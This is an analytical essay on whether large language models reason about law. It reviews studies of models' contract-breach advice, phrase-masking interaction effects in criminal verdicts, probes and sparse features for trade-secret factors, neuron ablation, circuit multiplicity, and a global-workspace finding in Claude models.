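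One reply is that a training objective doesn't determine which procedure a network learns. Pretraining is statistical in that it scores a network only on the probability it gives to the right token. Suppose a Wyoming judgment in the training text states the rule that the law of the place of the accident applies, describes an accident in Kansas, and then reads "we therefore apply the law of". A network could predict "Wyoming" because courts often apply their own state's law, or it could combine the rule with the place of the accident and predict "Kansas". The second procedure predicts such judgments better, so training may favour it, and it looks a lot like applying a rule. This is similar to multiple realisability, since the objective rewards the right output however the network produces it.

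This reply shows only that a network could have learned to apply the rule. If most accidents in the training text happened in the court's own state, the crude guess would do nearly as well as the rule, and training might never replace it. Janeček wants a causal account of how a model reaches its answer, and the reply doesn't supply one. But without such an account, he can't yet be sure of his own conclusion that the process doesn't amount to interpretation.

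His ranking proposal relies on the same poorly understood processing. A model's probabilities can differ greatly from what people think, as the sculptor's bathtub of paint showed. A reading can also be closely related to a rule's words and still be bad law.

In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen (2025) accept for the sake of argument that LLMs could closely match ordinary people's answers. They object instead that the ordinary meaning of a law is what a reasonable reader would take from it, and that deciding what is reasonable requires a value judgment that no amount of data can supply.

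Their best example is *Bostock v. Clayton County*, in which the US Supreme Court considered whether a 1964 ban on discrimination because of "sex" protects gay and transgender employees. Justices Gorsuch and Alito both claimed to follow the statute's ordinary meaning and reached opposite conclusions. Part of their disagreement was over whether attitudes to homosexuality in 1964 were relevant context. Attention makes an LLM's answer depend on the context in the prompt, but someone still has to decide what context to include.

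Pruss and Allen also argue that a judge who let a model decide a case would be abandoning her role, just as if she had polled the public or flipped a coin. The reply about training objectives doesn't answer this, because even a model that had learned exactly the procedure of a careful judge would have no legal authority to decide. But authority is separate from ability, since a retired judge may reason just as she did on the bench even though her opinions no longer bind anyone.

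Their point about context is more directly relevant to how models reason. A model given both the statute and its history might weigh which parts matter, as a judge does. Pruss and Allen would presumably object that the developers' and raters' values then influence the choice unnoticed. That worry is reasonable, because training can give models very different attitudes to the same legal question.

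### Five models and one contract question

Contract lawyers have long disagreed about whether it is wrong to break a contract if the other party is fully compensated. Suppose a joiner has agreed to build a bookcase, and another customer offers her $500 more for the same week. If the first customer can hire someone else for an extra $200, the joiner can pay that $200 and still be $300 better off. Lawyers call this payment expectation damages, because it leaves the customer as well off as if the joiner had kept the contract. Some theorists call such a breach efficient and see nothing wrong with it, while others think the joiner should keep her promise.

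In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner and Krzus (2025) put such cases to five leading models and collected 158,388 recommendations. In the baseline condition, which didn't tell the models to act as an attorney, GPT-5 advised breach 100% of the time, compared with 71.3% for Gemini Pro and 3.9% for Claude Opus 4.1. Yet every model correctly calculated the point at which breach became economically rational, about $2,001, according to Rizner's summary of the paper.

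As far as outsiders know, these models are all pretrained and instruction-trained transformers. If this broadly shared design determined their legal outlook, their advice should have been much more similar. Rizner suggests that different normative guardrails may explain the differences in advice, which would make training after pretraining the likely source. The experiment can't confirm this, because the models also differ in size, pretraining data and details of design that their developers don't publish.

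The large number of recommendations makes each model's rate precise, but the study covered only five models and one type of dispute. It is a working paper, and at least one of the people who wrote it, Rizner, works at Filevine, a legal technology company. Newer models have since replaced those it tested. Still, a gap of 96 percentage points is far too large to be chance.

Rizner and Krzus also found one way in which the models resembled people. Some contracts have a liquidated-damages clause, which sets in advance what a party must pay for breaking the contract. In earlier experiments by Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, people were more willing to break a contract that had such a clause. The clause also raised the rate at which the models advised breach, by 8.9 percentage points on average and by 18.1 points for Claude Opus 4.1. So a model can respond to a change in the contract as people do even when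 its overall advice differs greatly from another model's.

Telling the models to act as the client's attorney had no consistent effect. It raised the rate by 24.4 points for Claude Opus 4.1, lowered it by 21.0 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and left GPT-5 at 100%. If all the models had learned the same idea of a lawyer's role, the rates for Claude and Gemini should at least have moved in the same direction, unless one started above and the other below the rate they had learned as normal for legal advice.

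The models may agree about contract law and still give different advice. A lawyer can believe that the law permits breach if the client pays damages, yet advise her to keep her word to protect her reputation. Researchers could test this by asking each model separately what the law requires and what the client should do.

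## Which phrases in a case drive the verdict

Models with similar designs can give opposite advice about the same contract, so researchers have to test a particular model on a particular case to learn what its verdict depends on. They can hide parts of the case and record how the probability of the verdict changes. In *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) hid every combination of ten phrases per case. GPT-3.5's explanations on LegalBench had already shown that a right answer can come with a wrong reason, but Chen and colleagues measured the effects of the phrases instead of asking the models for reasons. They conclude that more than half of what the models' verdicts depend on is legally unsound, even when the verdicts are right.

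### Hiding phrases in every combination

Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with the sentence "Andy threatened Bob and took his smartphone" and the verdict "robbery". A program runs the model on the sentence with various phrases hidden. It hides a phrase by replacing the input numbers that represent its tokens with fixed filler values. The program then adds up log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) over the tokens in the verdict to get a score, where *p* is the probability that the model assigns to each token. For a one-token verdict, a score of 0 means a probability of 50%, and a higher score means a more probable verdict.

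Suppose that two phrases give these invented scores.

| Visible phrases | Score for "robbery" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2 | 12% |
| "threatened" | −1 | 27% |
| "took his smartphone" | 0 | 50% |
| Both | 4 | 98% |

On its own, "threatened" raises the score by 1 and "took his smartphone" raises it by 2. If that were all, showing both would bring the score from −2 to 1. It reaches 4, so the combination adds another 3. Chen and colleagues call this an AND interaction effect, the amount that a set of phrases adds only when all of them are visible. For a set *S*, the formula is

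*I*(*S*) = Σ (−1)^(|*S*| − |*T*|) · *v*(*T*), summed over every subset *T* of *S*,

where *v*(*T*) is the score with only the phrases in *T* visible and |*S*| is the number of phrases in *S*. For the pair, this gives 4 − (−1) − 0 + (−2) = 3. A large effect here makes legal sense, because robbery requires both taking something and using force or a threat.

Other phrases can stand in for each other. If a story mentions both a punch and a blow with the fist, either may be enough to suggest violence. An OR interaction effect is the amount that a set of phrases adds to the score when at least one of them is visible. The program splits every score into a part for AND effects and a part for OR effects. It searches for the split that minimizes the total strength of the effects, where strength is the size of an effect regardless of its sign.

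Ten phrases can be visible or hidden in 1,024 combinations, which allows for 2,048 AND and OR effects. Chen and colleagues keep only the effects that exceed a small threshold.

### Relevant, irrelevant and forbidden phrases

Sixteen legal experts and volunteers sorted the phrases in each case into three classes by majority vote. The group included two master's students and three people with more than eight years' experience as criminal trial judges. Relevant phrases directly support the verdict. Irrelevant phrases give background, such as the time of day. Forbidden phrases are misleading, usually because they describe what someone other than the defendant did.

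An AND effect is "reliable" if its set contains at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden ones. An OR effect is divided equally among its phrases, and only the relevant phrases' share is reliable. The ratio of reliable effects is the total strength of the reliable effects divided by that of all effects that passed the threshold.

For example, suppose a model has an AND effect of +0.5 for "bit", an AND effect of −0.3 for "bit" and "death" together, and an OR effect of +0.2 for "bit" or "morning". If "death" is forbidden and "morning" is irrelevant, the reliable strength is 0.5 plus half of the 0.2 OR effect, or 0.6. The total strength, ignoring signs, is 1.0, so the ratio is 60%.

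### Andy's axe and Bob's shovel

In the main example, two defendants, Andy and Bob, deceive Charlie, and the three argue. Andy chases Charlie with an axe and bites him, injuring him slightly. Bob hits Charlie with a shovel, and Charlie dies. The models had to name Andy's crime. SaulLM-7B, trained on English-language legal texts, answered "assault", and BAI-Law-13B, trained on Chinese ones, answered "intentional injury". Chen and colleagues count both answers as correct under the respective countries' laws.

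The phrases about Bob's actions and Charlie's death were forbidden, but they had some of the strongest effects on SaulLM's score for "assault".

| Phrase | Class | AND effect of the phrase alone |
|---|---|---|
| "slightly injured" | Relevant | +0.47 |
| "bit" | Relevant | +0.33 |
| "with a shovel" | Forbidden | +0.93 |
| "injuring" | Forbidden | +0.19 |
| "death" | Forbidden | −1.04 |

Only 41.5% of the total effect was reliable. BAI-Law did slightly better at 44.5%, but "death" was again among the strong effects, at −0.43. Chen and colleagues infer that SaulLM tends to memorise sensitive words, such as the names of weapons, together with verdicts instead of working out who did what.

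The classes are open to some dispute, and Andy and Bob's case is less clear than the word "forbidden" suggests. They had deceived Charlie together, and many legal systems hold people responsible for what their partners do in a joint crime, so a careful lawyer would want to know whether Andy shared responsibility for the death. Three of the 16 annotators marked "hit" as relevant to Andy, and one marked "death" as relevant. Chen and colleagues chose simple cases to avoid such disagreements, and most annotators did agree.

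Both models also got Andy's crime right. If SaulLM only matched words to charges, it might well have answered "murder" for a story with an axe, a shovel and a death. A more direct test would swap the two men's actions, so that Bob bites Charlie and Andy hits him with the shovel. A model that tracks who did what should then give Andy a more serious charge, while one that only matches words should give the same answer as before.

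### Four models and five sets of cases

Besides the two legal models, Chen and colleagues tested two general ones, Qwen2.5-14B and a 14-billion-weight model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They randomly selected 100 cases for each task from five existing collections, two in English and three in Chinese. Two senior legal experts picked the ten phrases in each case. The same four models appear in the preprint, *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024).

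Chen and colleagues report that, on average, more than half of the effects were unreliable for both general and legal models. In the individual cases they analyse, the ratio of reliable effects ranges from about 30% to 87%.

Part of that range comes from differences between the cases. Andy's case has four relevant phrases, two irrelevant and four forbidden. If a model's AND effects were spread evenly over all possible sets of three phrases, only 17% of their strength would be reliable. In a robbery case with three relevant phrases, seven irrelevant and none forbidden, the same even spread would give 71%. A ratio of 50% can therefore be high in one case and low in another, so comparing cases requires a baseline like this. Even against a baseline, SaulLM does not do well in Andy's case, since equal effects for each of the ten single phrases would give 40%, about what SaulLM got.

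The researchers added some of the irrelevant material themselves. They condensed each illustrated case to its most informative words, then inserted emotional words or an occupation into some cases to see whether these affected the score. This is a reasonable stress test, but it makes those ratios a poor estimate of how models treat ordinary court files. In one case about a fight, the annotators classed "dissatisfaction" and "anger" as irrelevant to an assault, although courts in some legal systems consider a defendant's state of mind when judging how serious an offence was.

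The second finding is that most of the influence on the models' verdicts came from single phrases and small combinations of phrases. Chen and colleagues say this challenges the belief that LLMs can reason in long chains, and they compare the models to programs that count words and ignore their order. But they told the models to "briefly answer the specific charge in one word" and scored that answer directly. The model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs therefore couldn't write a chain of thought, and the experiment can't show what it would do with one.

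Simple cases also take only a few phrases to decide. In the robbery story, the word "robbed" had by far the strongest effect on SaulLM's score, at +1.62. A judge who read that two men with a knife robbed somebody wouldn't need to combine eight facts to name the crime. Cases where the verdict depends on an exception to an exception would be a better test, since a competent reasoner would have to use larger combinations of phrases.

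Third, Chen and colleagues found that positive and negative effects largely offset each other. They measure the offset as 1 minus the ratio of net effect to total strength, netting AND and OR effects separately. AND effects of +6 and −4 would give 1 − 2/10, or 80%. The offset was between 63% and 98% in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and case collection. The exception was SaulLM on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, at 30%. The two general models scored 96% and 98% on that collection.

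They interpret the offsetting as a sign of noise and ambiguity, which it may be, but weighing evidence also produces it. If a blow raises the score for assault and a claim of self-defence lowers it, the effects offset each other because the model has responded to both sides of the case. A high value is more worrying when every fact supports the same verdict, but the overall figures don't separate those cases from contested ones.

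### When the victim is a judge

In the robbery story, Andy is walking home from work late at night when two men with a knife rob him. Chen and colleagues changed only his occupation. SaulLM's answer was "robbery" when Andy was a judge, a lawyer or a policeman, but "not mentioned" when he was a volunteer or a programmer.

The model's answer changed with the victim's occupation, and this may be the most persuasive evidence in the paper because it doesn't depend on the theory of interaction effects. Robbing a programmer and robbing a judge are both robbery, so a model that has mastered the concept shouldn't change its answer. But the change is hard to interpret, because the prompt ended with "The specific charge is" and the story doesn't mention a charge, so "Not mentioned" could be a literal reply. In that case, the occupation changed how the model read the question, which is a flaw but not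 necessarily a bias in favour of judges.

The interaction effects explain little of what happened. Chen and colleagues point out that "a judge" alone added 0.19 to the robbery score, but "a programmer" added 0.20, and the answer for the programmer was "not mentioned". They also note that the combined effect of the occupation, "a day's work" and "belongings" fell from 0.22 for the judge to 0.06 for the volunteer. Their rule counts that effect as reliable because "belongings" is a relevant phrase and nothing in the set is forbidden. The ratio of reliable effects doesn't distinguish the two answers either.

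| Victim's occupation | SaulLM's answer | Ratio of reliable effects on the robbery score |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Robbery | 81.4% |
| Lawyer | Robbery | 82.6% |
| Programmer | Not mentioned | 82.9% |
| Volunteer | Not mentioned | 84.0% |
| Policeman | Robbery | 84.2% |

BAI-Law answered "robbery" for all five occupations, but its ratio varied more, from 78.9% for the judge to 87.1% for the policeman. In another story, a defendant steals a package. Changing his occupation from lawyer to programmer changed SaulLM's answer from "larceny" to "theft", which are two names for nearly the same offence.

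### An exact fit and a short list

Chen and colleagues base their claim that the effects represent the model's "inference patterns" on two mathematical results. One is that the effects add up exactly to the model's score for every combination of visible and hidden phrases. This would be true of any scores, even random ones, because ten phrases give 1,024 scores, and 1,023 AND effects plus a starting score are always enough to reproduce them. The exact fit therefore can't show that the model uses these combinations.

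The other result is sparsity, meaning that a few effects account for nearly all of the score. This is informative, because random scores would need almost all the effects. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) proves that sparsity follows from three conditions: very large combinations have no effect, the network's average confidence rises as more of the input becomes visible, and its confidence doesn't fall too sharply when parts are hidden. Two of the people who wrote that paper also worked on the legal one.

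These conditions plausibly hold for recognising a dog in a partly covered photograph, but less obviously for legal cases, where one more fact, such as an alibi, can reverse the verdict. Ren and colleagues also attribute sparsity to the task rather than the network's architecture. If they are right, a person who judged the same partly hidden cases might well produce a short list too, so finding one in a model is weak evidence about how the model works inside.

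The lists in the legal experiments are also less complete than they look. In SaulLM's verdict on the fight, the 50 strongest effects had an average strength of 0.078 and the other 1,998 an average of 0.005, so the weak effects had a combined strength of about 10, compared with 3.9 for the strong ones. The short list may still predict the scores well if the weak effects have randomly mixed signs and mostly offset each other. Chen and colleagues give no figure for how well the short list predicts the scores on its own.

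They also adjusted the method in two ways that favour short lists. The program picks the split between AND and OR effects that minimises their total strength, and the researchers trained the filler values for hidden phrases to produce the sparsest effects. Both choices make sense if the aim is a concise description, but because they favour sparse results, sparsity is weaker evidence that the description is right.

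Better evidence comes from a separate group at Berkeley. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) fitted short lists of interactions to the outputs of language models, then tested the lists on 10,000 random combinations of hidden words or sentences. The lists predicted the outputs up to 20% better than methods that weight each word or sentence separately. In the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", for instance, SPEX picks out "never fails" as a unit, whereas methods with separate weights score "never" and "fails" as individually positive. On questions that require facts from several encyclopedia articles, the interactions also matched the sentences that people had marked as necessary. A follow-up, *ProxySPEX* (2025), cites further research that found similar sparsity in transformers.

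So it is fairly credible that a few interactions can summarise a model's output. But Kang and colleagues used a different kind of interaction, which depends on whether the number of hidden phrases in a set is odd or even. A single AND effect of three phrases, which occurs only when all three are present, becomes eight terms in their system. Two short lists of interactions can both predict a model's scores while describing different combinations of phrases. Good predictions alone don't show which list, if either, matches the steps inside the model.

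Kang and colleagues also warn that AND effects amplify noise. An AND effect for five phrases adds and subtracts 32 scores, so if each score has an independent error of the same size, the error in the effect is about 5.7 times the error in a single score. For ten phrases, it is 32 times the error in a single score. A model's scores have no sampling error here, but AND effects could amplify its quirks on strange inputs in the same way. Chen and colleagues found mostly small combinations, which suggests that such quirks don't dominate their results.

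### What "death" means when the bite is hidden

The AND effect of a single phrase compares a version of the case in which only that phrase is visible with one in which all ten are hidden. With only "death" visible, a reader would know only that Andy and Bob each did something to Charlie, and that Charlie died. A lawyer who had to guess Andy's crime from that would reasonably consider homicide and think assault less likely. The effect of −1.04 for "death" may therefore reflect a sensible guess from incomplete facts, rather than the influence of Charlie's death on the verdict on Andy in the full case.

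An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a model gives these scores for "assault".

| Visible phrases | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| "bit" | 2 |
| "death" | −1 |
| Both | 2 |

When the input includes "bit", adding "death" doesn't change this model's output, which is how Chen and colleagues think a model should behave. Yet the AND effects are +2 for "bit", −1 for "death" and +1 for the two together. The effects involving "death", a forbidden phrase, make up half of the total strength of 4, so the ratio of reliable effects is 50%.

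The same scores also fit an effect of +3 for "bit" and an OR effect of −1 for "bit" or "death". The total strength is again 4, so a program that minimises total strength could return either description. But the ratio is now 87.5%, because half of the OR effect counts as reliable.

Researchers could test whether the death affects the verdict in the real case by hiding "death" and leaving everything else visible. The change in the score equals the sum of all the AND effects that include "death", plus the OR effect of "death" alone. Chen and colleagues could report this change without running the models again, because their 1,024 scores for each case already include the two needed for the comparison.

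Hiding phrases also creates inputs unlike anything in a model's training text. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues that a model trained in the usual way can't have learned from data what to predict for such inputs, so its predictions depend largely on its initial tendencies and training settings. This criticism applies to masking in general, and nobody seems to have published a rebuttal of the legal results specifically.

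Chen and colleagues defend masking as common practice, citing several well-known methods that use it. This doesn't answer the criticism, which also applies to those methods. They are more cautious about the fit, writing that it "partially guarantees" that the effects can roughly represent the model's inference patterns. An earlier paper from the same research group, *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024), acknowledges that a simpler model can match a network's outputs without using the same inference patterns, and presents the group's theory of interactions as progress towards solving this problem.

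The group's best reply may be that some effects recur across models. SaulLM and BAI-Law both had positive effects for "bit" and "slightly injured" in Andy's case, despite their different training and languages. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024), also from the group, develops a way to extract interactions that several networks share. Shared effects are less likely to be accidents of one network's response to filler values. But the paper lists distinguishing a network's logical reasoning as an unsolved problem. Agreement between models also doesn't make an effect legally sound, since "death" had a negative effect in both legal models.

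### The missing human comparison

All four models have 7 to 14 billion weights, and newer, larger models may depend less on irrelevant phrases. Chen and colleagues' version of the method requires a model's input numbers and token probabilities, which developers of closed models generally don't provide in full. Kang and colleagues applied their version to GPT-4o mini, a closed model, so a similar test of more recent systems may be possible.

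Chen and colleagues also compared the models with the classes the annotators assigned to phrases, not with how the annotators would judge the partly hidden cases. An annotator can mark "death" as forbidden and still be influenced by it. In the experiments by Flanagan and colleagues, a dog owner's irrelevant cruelty made people more willing to say he broke a rule, and the federal judges in the war-crimes appeal responded to the defendant's character. Both influences would count as unreliable effects under the rule for single phrases.

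Researchers could use the same procedure with people by dividing the 1,024 versions of the story among many participants, who would see blanks instead of filler values and rate how likely each crime is. The participants' ratio of reliable effects would be a much better standard than 100%. If it were near 40% in Andy's case, SaulLM's 41.5% would not be evidence that the model reasons differently from people, although a court might still object to both the model's reasoning and the participants'.

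## What neurons and internal features show

Hiding phrases shows how a model's output depends on its input, but not how the model gets from one to the other. With open models, whose weights anyone can download, researchers can also record and change the numbers the network computes as it processes a case.

Researchers use probing to find out whether a network's internal numbers contain a piece of information, such as whether Derek brought a dog. With ablation, they switch off part of the network to see whether the output depends on it. Circuit analysis, the most ambitious of these methods, aims to work out what steps the parts carry out together. Probing may find that a network holds the information that a dog is brown, even if the network never uses it. Ablation may show that a part is necessary without showing what it does, just as cutting a cash register's power cable stops the register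 but doesn't show how it adds.

### Legal factors in three small models

In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Kevin Ashley, who designed HYPO with Rissland, and Li Zhang looked for all 26 of CATO's legal factors inside Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 2B. They used versions that had only been pretrained.

Real trade-secret cases usually contain several factors at once, so Zhang and Ashley had an LLM write short passages that each express one target factor. They kept 6,992 of these, along with 901 passages that express none. For the factor that the plaintiff took no security measures, one passage describes a biotech company that kept its specifications on a shared drive with no access controls. Others use a different industry or the style of a court complaint. A second LLM labelled the passages and a third settled disagreements. A human check of 220 passages confirmed the labels for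 217.

Each probe is a formula that turns the network's internal state into a probability that the factor is present:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*w* · *h* + *b*)).

Here *h* is the list of numbers at one layer, averaged over the passage's tokens. Zhang and Ashley fitted the weights *w* and the constant *b* on about half the labelled passages, without changing the LLM, and tested the probes on the rest. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random passage with the factor higher than a random passage without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. At the best of three layers, the AUC was at least 0.998 for every factor in every model.

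However, a program that only counted words and pairs of adjacent words was also nearly perfect. A model's internal state carries information about the words it has just read, so the probes may have detected typical wording instead of a legal concept. Zhang and Ashley acknowledge this possibility and suggest testing the probes on passages that change the legal facts but keep similar wording, for example by having someone other than the plaintiff take the security measures. If a probe detects the concept, its output should change when the legal facts do.

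### Looking for single features

Single numbers in a network's internal state often mix several kinds of information. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to disentangle them. It rebuilds the state as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

*h* ≈ *c* + Σ*ⱼ* *a*(*j*) · *d*(*j*),

where *c* is a constant, *d*(*j*) is a pattern, called a feature, and *a*(*j*) is its strength. The dictionary for Qwen3-8B has 65,536 features, but at most 100 are active for any one token. Nobody tells the autoencoder what the features should mean, so researchers have to find out afterwards.

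Zhang and Ashley picked the features that best separated passages with a factor from those without it. At the middle layer of each model, classifiers that used one of these features had an average AUC of 0.94 to 0.95, and those that used five reached about 0.99. Classifiers that used five random features scored between 0.53 and 0.58. So a few features carry most of the information needed to tell the passages apart, but a feature could still track a phrase such as "access controls" rather than the factor itself.

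An AUC of 0.95 can also mean many false positives when few passages have the factor. The test set has about 135 passages with each factor and roughly 3,800 without it. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that caught 90% of the passages with the factor would also wrongly flag about 560 of those without it.

In Qwen3-1.7B, the same feature best predicted both whether the plaintiff's information could be reverse-engineered and whether the defendant had reverse-engineered it. A lawyer has to separate these factors, because a defendant may steal a secret he could have reverse-engineered. The feature may track the topic of reverse engineering, while other features may encode the distinction. In the two other models, a different feature best predicted each factor.

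The study includes no causal test. Zhang and Ashley didn't ask the models to decide a case, and they list suppressing or amplifying features as future work. Their results show that information corresponding to a lawyer's categories is present when a model reads a simple story, but not that the model would use that information to compare precedents as CATO does.

### Switching off neurons

In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) intervened in seven open models and tested them on Chinese, US and Swiss legal questions, as well as on mathematics, medicine, physical common sense and translation. The legal questions were all multiple choice and came from the LexEval, LexGLUE and LEXam collections.

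A neuron here is one of the numbers a layer computes on the way to its output. Onami and colleagues gave each neuron a score for each question:

score = *h* · ∂*P*/∂*h*,

where *h* is the neuron's activation, *P* is the probability of the right answer, and ∂*P*/∂*h* is the gradient, or how fast *P* changes as *h* changes. If a neuron has an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.03, its score is 0.06, so setting it to zero should lower the probability by about 6 percentage points. This is only an estimate, because the gradient may change along the way and neurons may affect one another. Onami and colleagues therefore averaged the scores over a set of training questions, set the top 0.5% of neurons to zero and tested the model on other questions. For comparison, they switched off the same number of random neurons.

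| Model and legal test | Accuracy, intact model | Top-scoring neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, US (LexGLUE) | 70.8% | 0.2% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, Swiss (LEXam) | 14.2% | 1.4% | 43.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, US (LexGLUE) | 20.0% | 15.0% | 46.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Swiss (LEXam) | 35.0% | 0.0% | 9.8% |

Qwen3-14B's accuracy depended on its roughly 8,400 highest-scoring neurons, and removing the same number of random neurons did not affect it.

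But the score fell too far to be explained by a loss of legal ability alone. The US questions have five options, so a model that knew no law could still get about 20% by guessing. A score of 0.2% suggests that the model mostly stopped giving usable answers. Switching off the same neurons also brought Qwen3-14B close to zero on nearly all the other tasks, so many of these neurons probably have little to do with law in particular.

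Onami and colleagues then looked for neurons that were in the top 0.5% for all seven tasks. There were 474 of these in Qwen3-14B and 2,055 in Llama-3.1-8B, over a third of its top-scoring neurons, but none in GPT-OSS-20B. When they spared these shared neurons and switched off the rest of a task's top 0.5%, the damage was largely confined to that task. This is better evidence of specialisation, although the tasks differ in language, length and answer format as well as subject.

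### When random damage helps

Qwen3-8B's score on Swiss law tripled from 14.2% when Onami and colleagues switched off random neurons. Switching off random neurons can't add legal knowledge, so the original score must have understated what the model could do. The scoring program may have rejected many of the model's original replies because of their format, which changed when the neurons were switched off. Something like this probably affected other baselines too. Gemma-4-E4B scored under 1% on the common-sense questions, which have only two options, so guessing would get about half of them right.

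Suppressing random neurons left performance almost unchanged in Qwen3-14B but not in most of the other models, although Onami and colleagues write that it had almost no effect. In 10 of the 21 combinations of model and legal test, random suppression raised accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, and in two it lowered accuracy by more than 25. Suppressing the top-scoring neurons still reduced performance far more in almost every case, so the score does find neurons that matter. It is much less certain whether they matter for legal reasoning or for producing an answer in the right format.

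### Three legal systems and shared neurons

If a model had something like a general legal skill, it might use some of the same neurons for tests from different countries. In five of the seven models, Onami and colleagues found relatively high overlap between the neurons for Chinese, US and Swiss law. In three models, when they suppressed the neurons for one legal test, scores on the other two also showed a weak tendency to fall. They suggest that some legal components may span jurisdictions.

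In four models, however, the legal neurons also overlapped substantially with those for medicine and physical common sense, which were also multiple-choice tests. The neurons shared by the three legal tests may therefore be for choosing between options or reading long, formal questions. A comparison with non-legal questions matched for language, length and number of options would help to show which explanation is right.

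The location of the important neurons seems to depend more on the model than on whether the question is about law, so it isn't evidence of a legal module either. In the two Gemma models, these neurons were mostly in the middle layers, in the part of each layer that transforms each position separately. In Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, they were concentrated in the attention part. Within each model, the pattern was similar for all seven tasks.

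### Several circuits for one task

Switching off a neuron that is needed only for legal questions would lower the model's score whether the neuron helps to recognise a statute, compare the facts with a rule, or recall a published answer. To learn what procedure the model follows, researchers have to find out what information its parts pass to one another.

In circuit analysis, researchers treat the network as a graph, with attention heads and other components as nodes and the connections between them as edges. They then look for a small set of connections that can do the task with the rest switched off. They often call such a circuit the mechanism behind the behaviour, which assumes that there is only one.

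*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption, mainly on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. One task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave the keys to", where the answer is "Mary". A program learned which of about 32,500 connections to keep so that the resulting circuit was small but accurate. It then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each completed every sentence correctly on its own. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all those in either circuit. After 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit, and the circuits' average accuracy was above 99%.

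This is strong evidence that a circuit found to work isn't necessarily the only one that could. It is less clear whether the intact network uses all these circuits. Chen, Jin and colleagues say that all of them are active in normal operation. But when the researchers removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, even though about 93% of the second circuit was still in place. So the second circuit doesn't simply take over when the first is removed. The search may partly assemble a working circuit from the network's components instead of finding one the network already relies on.

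They also found a circuit of only three connections that was 86.7% accurate by itself. Removing any one of the three from the full network left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%, which suggests that this small group matters to the intact network.

Conclusions about circuits can also depend on how researchers compare them. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained small transformers to write the next step of simple proofs, such as proving "*p* and *q*" from a proof of each. They compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero, using the ten attention heads that scored highest for involvement in each circuit. The overlap between the two sets of heads was 0.666 on a scale from 0 to 1. But many heads had tied scores, and the program had broken ties by the order of its list.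 When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap for the same circuits fell to 0.028.

Neither paper used legal material, and both studied models much smaller than today's chatbots. But there is little reason to expect legal circuits to be closer to unique, since legal questions mix more skills than completing a sentence with a name. If one team found a circuit in which a model checks a rule's text and then its purpose, another team might find one that gives the same verdicts by matching the case to a familiar type.

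Two circuits can also carry out the same procedure, so a claim about which variables a model computes could hold even if no claim about particular connections does. The swaps based on causal abstraction have this advantage if the map used to find the variables is suitably restricted.

Sheng and Fu also report an experiment that could be adapted for law. They identified components in the circuit for a combined proof that were not in the circuits for the simple steps it combines. In one model, switching these off lowered accuracy on the five kinds of combined proof from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on the simple steps stayed above 99%. A legal version could test whether a federal court may hear a case, which can depend on whether the parties come from different states and whether the claim exceeds $75,000. Researchers could look for components that a model needs to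 decide the whole question but not to check either condition separately. Such components would be evidence that the model combines the conditions instead of recalling a verdict.

### A workspace like the one in theories of the mind

According to global workspace theory, specialised processes in the human brain work in parallel and mostly without awareness, while a small amount of information enters a shared workspace. Many processes can then use that information, and the person can talk about it and reason with it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) reported a similar division in Anthropic's Claude models.

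Gurnee and colleagues first looked for the words that an internal state makes a model more likely to say, either immediately or later. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the state affects the network's last-layer state at the same and later positions, and averaged this effect over 1,000 texts to get a matrix. They then multiplied a state by this matrix and converted the result into word scores, as the network does after its last layer, to get a ranked list of words. They call this method the Jacobian lens, and they call the part of the state made up of a few patterns that each correspond to a word the J-space.

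Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time, so the intermediate concept was often a cause of the answer.

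Other tasks didn't depend on the J-space in this way. When the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, it named French as the language and gave "Bonjour" as the word for "hello", but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The researchers also removed the ten strongest word patterns at each position, over a wide range of layers. This nearly eliminated correct answers to questions with an unspoken step but hardly affected sentiment classification or finding answers in a text.

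Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory for the brain, call the discovery a landmark in a commentary that Anthropic invited (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). They also point out important differences between the model and the brain. Recurrent activity sustains the brain's workspace but is largely absent from the model. The brain's workspace probably has its own type of neuron, while the J-space shares its neurons with everything else in the model. About 25 word patterns can be active in the J-space at once, though many are related words for the same idea. Human working memory is usually thought to hold three or four items.

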